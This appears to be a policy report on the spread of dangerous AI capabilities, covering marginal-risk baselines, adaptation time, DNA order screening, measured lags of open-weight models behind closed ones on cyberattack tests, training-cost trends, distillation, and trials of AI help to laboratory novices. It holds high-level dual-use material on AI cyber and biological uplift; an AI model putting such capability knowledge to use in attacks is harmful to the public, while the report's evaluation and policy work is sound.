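Comparing each release only with what is already available can miss the cumulative danger, because every release changes the baseline for the next. Once a developer publishes a model slightly more capable than any other available, attackers have that model too. A competitor can then compare its own, slightly better model with the new baseline and again find only a small difference. Suppose each release raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by 5% over its previous level, and regulators block any release that would raise it by more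 than 10%. After 20 releases, the chance would be about 2.7 times what it was at the start, and regulators would have blocked none of them.

The first open image generators that people could fine-tune to depict a particular person, for example, added a lot of risk. A similar model published a year later would have added much less, because the harm was already possible. Judged by marginal risk alone, the later developer would have done little wrong, and a company that wants to publish something dangerous has a reason to let somebody else go first.

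Regulators could instead compare each model with what was available at a fixed date, or set an absolute limit on what any published model may help people do. They could still use marginal risk to decide whether a particular release matters, but not to justify an unlimited series of releases. The baseline can also fall, for example when companies fix their software or DNA suppliers start checking orders, and regulators could raise the limit on capabilities as these defences improve.

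Defenders of openness reasonably reply that blocking the twentieth release does nothing about the nineteen that people have already downloaded, and deprives users of a model that adds only 5% to the risk. That may be reason enough for a single developer to release its next model. But a government can look further ahead and consider that the twentieth release will become part of the baseline for judging the twenty-first.

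## The view that society should prepare for the spread

People who hold this view expect dangerous AI abilities to reach the public eventually, and they want society to be better protected when that happens. They would fix security flaws in software, check orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment while only a few companies have the most capable models. These measures help even against copies of models that nobody can recall, because attackers still have to get past them. But defenders have to finish this work before the abilities spread, and their record in 2026 was mixed.

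### The adaptation buffer

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time defenders have to prepare. The buffer starts when people can see clearly what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, usually because a frontier model can already do it, and ends when models with the same ability are widely available. Open models trail the frontier by only months, so without efforts to lengthen it, the buffer is short.

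One way to give society more time to prepare is to delay the open release of models with new abilities. Toner values the current pattern, in which companies keep new frontier models private and open equivalents follow later. When she questions people who call for nonproliferation, she often finds that they want something similar, such as a delay of a year or two before open release.

Defenders can also gain time if the danger is seen earlier. Suppose a developer's tests show, six months before its next model is ready, that the model will probably be able to guide a novice through a dangerous procedure. If open models catch up nine months after it appears, defenders have fifteen months to prepare instead of nine, without anyone having to withhold anything. Toner cites OpenAI's statement that, according to several tests, its models are "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known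 biological threats. She concluded in 2025 that the buffer period for that ability had already begun.

*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that American export law can hinder such tests. Many leading biosecurity experts are foreign citizens. If an American tester shows a Canadian colleague in the same office how a model answered a question about weaponising a pathogen, the law may treat the conversation as an export to Canada. Permission can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish testing within weeks. A company can leave out its foreign experts, but this makes the tests worse. Bloomfield and colleagues want clear guidance and a narrow exemption for approved testers.

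Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short. A new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving almost no time to adapt. Operators of critical infrastructure might find it extremely hard to change their security practices. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". She also limits the argument to misuse by people, because society has far less experience of adapting to machines that might escape human control.

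### Between a capability and its harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability while taking its existence and spread as given. The paper compares this to climate policy, where countries can cut emissions or prepare for a warmer world, and usually do some of both.

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides the path to harm into five stages. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it in a potentially harmful way, that use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Controls on models act on the first two stages, while adaptation can act on any of the last three. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive, defence makes that use less likely to cause the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage that follows.

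One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid. As a form of avoidance, governments could deter the group by agreeing to track and prosecute cyberterrorists across borders. The grid's operator could use AI to find and repair flaws in its software, and share warnings with other operators, making the attack more likely to fail. If the power fails anyway, hospitals with backup power can keep treating patients while engineers follow a restart plan they have already practised.

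The stages that Bernardi and colleagues describe also fit a biological attack, though they do not work through one. Suppose a small group asks a downloaded model how to make a dangerous virus. Companies that sell DNA could refuse the group's order, and a good chance of being identified afterwards might deter the group from trying. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) includes attribution, or working out who was responsible, in its plan for biological defence. If the group releases the virus, masks and early detection could stop it from infecting many people. Vaccines, treatments and spare hospital beds would limit the deaths from an outbreak.

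The value of several layers is easy to see in a simple formula:

expected harm = chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds × damage if it succeeds

If avoidance, defence and remedy each halve the expected harm, together they reduce it to an eighth. If avoidance then fails completely, the other two still keep it to a quarter. Real layers are less independent than this, because a well-funded attacker who can get around DNA screening can probably get past other defences too. Bernardi and colleagues offer their measures as examples for planning and make no claim about how well each would work. They also note that knowing about a danger isn't enough, since society took decades to act on smoking after the harm was widely understood.

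### The argument against relying on nonproliferation

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should put most of their effort into this kind of resilience. Nuclear nonproliferation required an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Kapoor and Narayanan think it was at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. They see no such bottleneck in AI, where the main techniques are well known and a rival state can match the most advanced models within months.

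Enforcement would therefore have to reach much further. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that serious enforcement would restrict open-weight models and even access to capable models through companies' own services. Governments would need continuing authority over which models anyone could release. They built one control system for nuclear weapons, but they might have to build a new one for the next powerful digital technology.

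Kapoor and Narayanan think a restriction needs a stronger justification when it comes before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They also mention that the United States accepted more government surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite, an example that points the other way.

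Supporters of this view also worry about relying on nonproliferation as the main defence. A single discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat it, and nobody would have prepared for the consequences.

The claim about bottlenecks is more convincing for running a model than for training one. The line between control and resilience is also less clear than the essay suggests, and part of the disagreement is about which chokepoint to use. Kapoor and Narayanan support screening DNA orders, but screening also acts before any harm, burdens innocent companies and scientists, and entered American policy through an executive order. Screening is easier to defend than controls on AI because few people need DNA from a dangerous pathogen, while hundreds of millions use AI.

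*You Can't Export-Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, compares AI to malware rather than uranium. It recommends protecting the places where people use models, such as cloud services and identity systems. Monitoring those places would miss private copies, but protecting the targets of attacks would still help.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have neglected resilience because it is hard to organize. Congress has to pass laws and provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and utilities have to act, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. This explains the neglect well, but it also gives reason to doubt the plan, since a government that is bad at ordinary policymaking may not build resilience in time.

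### What defenders did with their time in 2026

Defenders have had the clearest head start in software. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos, is very close to what Toner proposed.

Finding software flaws has become much easier. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. The number of publicly recorded flaws has also grown quickly. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 in 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count was 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of what the company was seeing to AI.

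The total shows that people are finding and recording more flaws, not that software has become less safe. Many of the flaws existed before anyone recorded them. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, points out that the flaws also differ greatly in how easily an attacker can use them. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, part of the growth is because more organisations can now issue the official identifiers.

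KIberblick also reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4%, which is good evidence that most newly recorded flaws don't lead to attacks. But because the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws doubled too, to roughly 1,400 instead of 670. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google found exploitation had grown by almost 100%. The share may also rise later, because attackers had had little time to use many of the year's flaws by mid-November. Zero Day Clock counted only 57,883 new records in the first eight months of 2026, so around 40,000 of the year's flaws were less than three months old at that point.

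AI doesn't yet seem to have helped attackers as much as defenders feared. In July, a VulnCheck researcher said that AI was helping people research security flaws more than exploit them, and that attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws it had discovered (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). This may be because attackers don't need new flaws. In the first week of September, decoy computers still recorded attempts to use flaws published in 2017 and 2018.

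Software flaws have been fixed much more slowly than they have been found. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has found in open-source software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the people who maintain the software. That is a repair rate of about 4%. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) adds that between early September and early November, Anthropic recorded nearly 12,000 more findings but only 15 more fixes.

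The 217 figure is probably too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compares it with Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 findings that maintainers have patched, whether or not they replied to the report. That would be about 12% of the findings reported. Neither number includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make privately to their own products, so the ledger can't show how much Project Glasswing has fixed altogether. It also doesn't show how many users have installed the patches. VulnCheck, the ledger's harshest critic, sells vulnerability data and has a reason to play down a competitor's discoveries. But even at 12%, public repairs are far behind the number of reports.

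There are now too few people to check the findings. By October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed about 6,000 of them. It also sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for all the findings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, checked 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described vulnerabilities of low severity.

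KIberblick runs a small project that checks each finding before reporting it, and says maintainers have fixed the problems in 80% of its 120 reports. This is a small, self-reported sample, but it suggests maintainers act faster when somebody else has done the checking. AI companies could therefore help more by paying for reviewers and repairs than by sending longer lists of findings.

### Screening orders for DNA

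Defenders against biological attacks have a different kind of chokepoint, the sale of synthetic DNA. Laboratories often order it from specialised companies, which can check the customer and compare the order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. These checks work the same way whether the customer got advice from an open model, a closed model or a textbook.

Screening of synthetic DNA orders was voluntary in the United States until 5 November 2026, when the White House issued a binding policy, 15 months after its own deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA), and report suspicious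 orders. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software. New benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Some suppliers may screen all their customers anyway, but one that serves only private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to combine two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier. A law would also be harder for a later president to undo.

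The policy has other gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it applies only within the United States and doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). People can also modify existing DNA instead of ordering new DNA. NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get enough money. Gronvall considers screening necessary but wants more spent on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

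Other governments are working on screening too. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep selling in the United States.

Screening by only some suppliers leaves a serious weakness because an attacker needs only one careless supplier. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a target for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through, since attackers who knew could go directly to those suppliers.

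AI may make screening less reliable, since a determined person could use biological design tools to evade it. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes an experimental Google DeepMind system that puts a watermark in AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. The watermark would help only if the design tool's maker added it.

The American policy takes full effect in October 2027. By then, more than two years will have passed since Toner judged that the buffer for known pathogens had begun, and checks may still not be mandatory for many private buyers.

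### Why some defences take years

A software patch is a file, so it can spread as easily as a model. A company that runs an online service can write a patch and install it for all its customers within days, sometimes hours. Patching takes much longer when thousands of other organisations have to install the patch themselves. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that Moody's had found organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are exploiting.

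Attackers can move much faster than defenders. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes an experiment with decoy copies of OpenEMR, a free medical-records program. Its makers estimate that 100,000 health-care providers use it. VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in the program on 8 November, and attackers began using five of them against the decoys within 24 hours. Before installing an update, a clinic has to make sure it won't interrupt patient care, and a small clinic may have nobody whose main job is computer security.

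Power grids change more slowly still. Much of their equipment is meant to last for decades, and engineers may have to wait for a planned shutdown to update it. Some old devices can't run modern security software, so operators have to replace them or isolate them from the network.

AI can speed up the design of a vaccine more easily than its trials or delivery. Scientists can design a candidate in days, but testing whether it protects people, manufacturing it and delivering it take longer, and nobody can safely skip these steps. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after the virus's genome was published. That was far faster than for any earlier vaccine, but many countries waited much longer for enough doses.

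Work on defences that are slow to build therefore has to begin before anyone knows exactly what the attack will be. Some of the measures Toner lists suit this well, including broad-spectrum antivirals, factories that can quickly expand vaccine production, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. They would also help against a natural pandemic, just as practice at restarting a power grid would help after a storm. Governments can therefore justify paying for them even if they doubt that AI will ever help anyone make a virus.

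## How quickly advanced abilities become cheap and public

During 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three to seven months on most tests. Hacking skill usually took longer than general ability to become public. The cost of training a model to a given level falls steeply every year, and developers cut it further by using published methods and training on stronger models' answers. Running the largest open models privately is still expensive, but companies that serve many customers can offer them very cheaply.

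### How AISI measured the lag in hacking

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made its first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI chose these two because each may have been the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out.

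AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, breaking a cipher or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suited a technical person who knew little about security, 25 suited someone with one to three years in the field, 19 needed three to ten years of experience, and 8 needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

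AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated break-in to a company network. The attacker starts with a foothold and must complete 32 steps in order, across four sections of the network and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model released seven months before it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got furthest, followed by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and both nearly finished, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

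AISI estimated from these results that the lag was 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It trusts the short tasks more because it had only a few simulated networks. When a model stalled on a network, AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. The networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might still fail against a well-defended company. But AISI didn't try especially hard to get the best out of the open models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

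A more important limit was that the closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched all came out before April 2026. That month, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The July results couldn't show whether open models would match those jumps as quickly.

### What the test runs cost

At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI also compared prices on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open models through other hosting companies, so it may have paid different amounts. V4-Pro is also worse value for a long attack than its price suggests,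 because it didn't get as far.

Long runs are fairly cheap because an AI system working by itself repeatedly rereads its own earlier steps, and companies charge less for text the model has already processed. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists GLM-5.2's prices as $1.40 per million tokens of new input, $0.26 for repeated input and $4.40 for output. A run of 100 million tokens would cost $140 if they were all new input and $26 if they were all repeated input, so most of the tokens in AISI's $46 run were probably repeats.

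Harder jobs cost more. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, for six attacks on the Firefox browser and spent roughly $1,000 on each.

### From Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The next major open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, looked much less dangerous than its general ability suggested. AISI tested it with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, a few days before Moonshot published the weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a given software flaw into an exploit, or working attack. NIST reports that K3 achieved the most serious outcome, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, in none of 41 tries, while the strongest models averaged 20 of 41.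 K3's overall score was 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that K3 was only 95 days behind the frontier on general benchmarks when its weights came out. A model can be close to the frontier in ordinary work and still lack one of the abilities that worry governments most.

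Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, scoring 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, but trailed both on ExploitBench. In October, it was the best open model on an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from several cyber benchmarks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that its score on the index matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier, a lag that the CyberGym result alone would not have shown.

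Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier in June, on three new simulated networks. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes one network with up-to-date antivirus software and basic security settings, where the attacker started inside. K3.1 Pro completed all 23 steps in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, where the attacker started outside with only a vulnerable website to attack, K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did, though it reached step 21. With so few attempts, either model could easily be somewhat better than the other.

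Neither model could break into the third network, which had no known weaknesses, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into it in every run they completed. AISI expects open-weight models to gain the abilities of today's most advanced closed models during 2027.

Moonshot first offered K3.1 Pro through its own service in October, about four and a half months after Mythos 5 came out, so AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held while the level of openly available hacking ability had risen. This largely answers the question that its July study left open, at least for attacks on networks. AISI didn't test how well K3.1 Pro writes exploits, which it had found to be a weakness in K3. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot says it cut hacking data from the model before releasing the weights, so the model may still be weaker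 at writing exploits.

In May, Dario Amodei had said that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The December result shows a gap of less than six months, though it covers only one kind of attack.

There is much less evidence about biology. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

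### Why the estimates differ

Raschka estimates that the best open model on 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the most advanced models. It scored 337 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

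This is about half of Epoch AI's October estimate for hacking, mainly because the index measures general ability, but also because the estimate came too early to include the weights of K3.1 Pro. On Epoch AI's own general index, Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months since January.

The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later, because no better open model had appeared. Measuring only on release days therefore gives a shorter lag than averaging over the whole year.

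Researchers also have to decide which closed models to count. Raschka includes only those available to the public and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. AISI counted Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to approved customers, and tested it with its safeguards switched off. The lag would be longer still if it were measured from when a developer first had a working model internally, but outsiders rarely know that date.

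The estimated lag between open and closed models can roughly double depending on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison based on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. This would make open models look closer than they are only if their developers do it more than developers of closed models, which is plausible but hard to check.

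Trends are even less reliable than single estimates. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a line to open models' past lags on one Artificial Analysis index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin didn't take this very seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Raschka happened to measure the lag on 3 December and found that it was three months.

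A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much better the closed models are. AISI placed GLM-5.2 only four months behind on short tasks, yet CAISI judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. They can both be right, because the strongest models had improved sharply in April. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks models can complete, measured in human working time. At that lag, closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can.

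Suppose closed models can do 12-hour tasks and open models can do 7-hour tasks, and both lengths double every five and a half months, which is Mozilla's figure for closed models. A year later, closed models could do tasks of about 54.4 hours and open models tasks of about 31.8 hours. Open models would be the same number of months behind, but the gap in task length would have grown from 5 hours to about 23. The wider gap matters when attackers and defenders compete directly, but much less when an attacker needs only a fixed capability.

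The baseline rates in Commey's model of withholding imply that sophisticated adversaries wait about 13 months on average for a substitute and ordinary defenders about 17. Recent frontier abilities have become public in less than half that time. A public release ends the wait for both groups on the same day.

### Training the same ability for less

Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. They clean their data better, change the structure of the model, or improve the steps that adjust its weights. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that these gains in efficiency amount to about sixfold a year. If the price of computation stays the same, the cost of reaching a fixed capability after *t* years is:

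original cost ÷ 6^t

If training costs fall sixfold a year, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $17 million after one year, $2.8 million after two and $0.46 million after three. Only large companies and governments can pay $100 million, but a small start-up could pay $0.46 million. The cost after three years depends heavily on the rate. It would be $3.7 million if costs fell threefold a year and $0.1 million if they fell tenfold.

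The calculation covers only the computation used for training. A developer also has to pay staff, collect data, run experiments that fail, and know the better methods. Efficiency may also improve faster for some abilities than for others.

Cheaper hardware lowers the cost further. If the price of a unit of computation also fell by a quarter each year, the $0.46 million would become about $0.2 million. The cost of running a finished model can fall faster than this, because chips spend much of their time moving weights in and out of memory, which engineers can improve separately. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that performance in running models can improve much more than the chips' raw speed suggests.

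Over a few months, though, better algorithms save only a modest amount of computation. If the computation needed falls sixfold a year, a developer four months behind the leader would still need about 55% as much as the leader used, and one seven months behind would need about 35%. Companies with far fewer chips have stayed this close, so they probably save computation in other ways too.

AI companies can use each other's published methods. In an ordinary language model, a step called attention compares each token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. DeepSeek published a "sparse" version that makes only some of the comparisons. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* explains how Z.ai adapted it for GLM-5.2 and reduced the computation further. But a company that publishes its model's weights can still withhold other information, as Z.ai did with its training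 data and some of its methods.

Developers can also improve a model they already have by training it further. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* quotes Z.ai as crediting every gain to post-training, the later rounds of training. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says Moonshot used much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

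Each company needed only two or three months to produce its upgrade. The weights of GLM-5.2 and K3 were public, so a well-funded outsider could have tried to do the same. Kembery warned about this kind of gain after release.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The answers can include worked solutions to difficult problems, which would be slow and expensive to collect from human experts or to discover by trial and error. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights, so a company that keeps its weights private still passes on some of its model's ability to anyone who can buy enough answers.

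On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials had reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique.

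People disagree about how much distillation explains the progress of Chinese models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason those models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

K3's test results offer some support for the American view. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few good examples of exploits. The Decoder suggests that this is why K3 matched leading models on standard benchmarks but not in writing exploits. AISI had switched off such filters on the American models it tested, so its tests showed skills that a distiller could hardly have copied.

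But Moonshot may have spent less effort on hacking. K3.1 Pro's later success on simulated networks doesn't settle the question either, because it may have come from Moonshot's extra reinforcement learning or from general skill at long tasks, which filters don't block.

Ergo's position is also hard to interpret. Amazon has access to far more chips than Moonshot, yet its model was about three months further behind. Distillation could explain this if Chinese companies gained a lot from it and Amazon didn't use it, but Amazon may also have started later or given open models less priority.

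If distillation is the main reason the lag is short, American companies could lengthen the lag by detecting and blocking bulk collection of their models' answers. Blocking would gain less time if Chinese developers rely mostly on their own research and on published methods. It also wouldn't prevent distillation from open models, which anyone can run without an account. DeepSeek used R1's answers in January 2025 to train much smaller models, and published those too.

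### Free to download, expensive to run

Anyone with enough disk space can download a model, but running it at a useful speed usually requires fast memory large enough to hold all its weights. The memory needed is simple to estimate:

number of weights × bytes per weight

Developers often train a model with two bytes per weight, then compress it to one byte or half a byte, which usually makes it slightly less accurate. The table assumes half a byte per weight.

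| Model | Weights | Memory for the weights | Hardware that can hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **gpt-oss-20b** | 20 billion | 10 GB | A gaming card with 16 GB |
| **gpt-oss-120b** | 120 billion | 60 GB | One data-centre chip with 80 GB |
| **GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3** | 700 billion | 350 GB | A server with eight 80 GB chips |
| **Kimi K3** | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | At least 18 such chips, in several servers |

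These memory figures are minimums, because the model also needs memory for the text it is working on. K3 uses only some of its weights for each token, which reduces the computation but not the memory required, since the next token may need different weights. A user can keep part of a model in ordinary memory or on disk, but the model then runs much more slowly.

Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for K3, which would cost about $1.9 million to buy at $30,000 each, or about $190 an hour to rent at $3 an hour each. A company with thousands of customers can keep the chips busy all day and charge each customer very little. K3.1 Pro could complete one of AISI's simulated attacks for about $42 because AISI used it through an online service. An attacker who wanted to keep the attack secret from a hosting company would have to pay for all the chips. Renting 64 chips for ten hours would cost about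 $1,900, which a criminal gang could easily afford but most bored teenagers could not.

Advanced abilities also need less hardware over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less. This is faster than Toner's "couple of years". If the finding held for hacking, a model running on a gaming computer could match Mythos 5 by about the middle of 2027. It may not hold, because small models can store less detailed knowledge, and a 23-step attack gives them many chances to make a mistake.

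## How much AI models help people attempting mass harm

AI models help untrained people a great deal with written questions about dangerous biology. They helped much less, and possibly not at all, with the physical work in the largest laboratory trial so far. Terrorist groups already use chatbots, but the known cases involve guns, explosives and tactics. In the best-documented case, the users accessed the models through companies' own services, so the case is better evidence about those services' safeguards than about open weights.

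### From intention to attack

Someone who wants to kill many people with a chemical or biological weapon has to plan the attack, obtain materials and equipment, do skilled work to make the weapon, and deliver it, all without getting caught. A model can help most with planning, which depends largely on information. It can advise on obtaining materials, but a supplier may still refuse the order. It can explain a procedure or suggest why an experiment failed, but the user still needs practice to do the skilled work. Delivery depends on equipment, conditions on the day and the attackers' nerve. Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and plenty of money, but still did badly at large-scale production and delivery.

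Because an attack needs every step to work, the chances multiply:

chance of success = chance of a workable plan × chance of getting the materials × chance of making the weapon × chance of delivering it

If these chances are 50%, 20%, 10% and 50%, the attack succeeds 0.5% of the time. A model that made planning certain to succeed would double this to 1%. One that made every step 1.4 times as likely to succeed would raise it to 1.9%. Modest help with every step can therefore matter more than perfect help with one, although neither helps a group that has no way to get the materials.

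A model could also change how many people try. Someone who would have given up after a week of confusing reading might carry on if a chatbot kept answering questions. This effect is hard to measure because people who give up rarely leave a record.

Researchers can measure fairly directly how much a model helps with cyberattacks by running tests on simulated networks. For biological and chemical weapons, they have to find out what people can do with a model's advice.

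### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on skilled work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of them work at Active Site, a research organisation. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

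The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

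The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet group, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The companies' filters for dangerous requests were switched off, so the filters can't explain a weak result.

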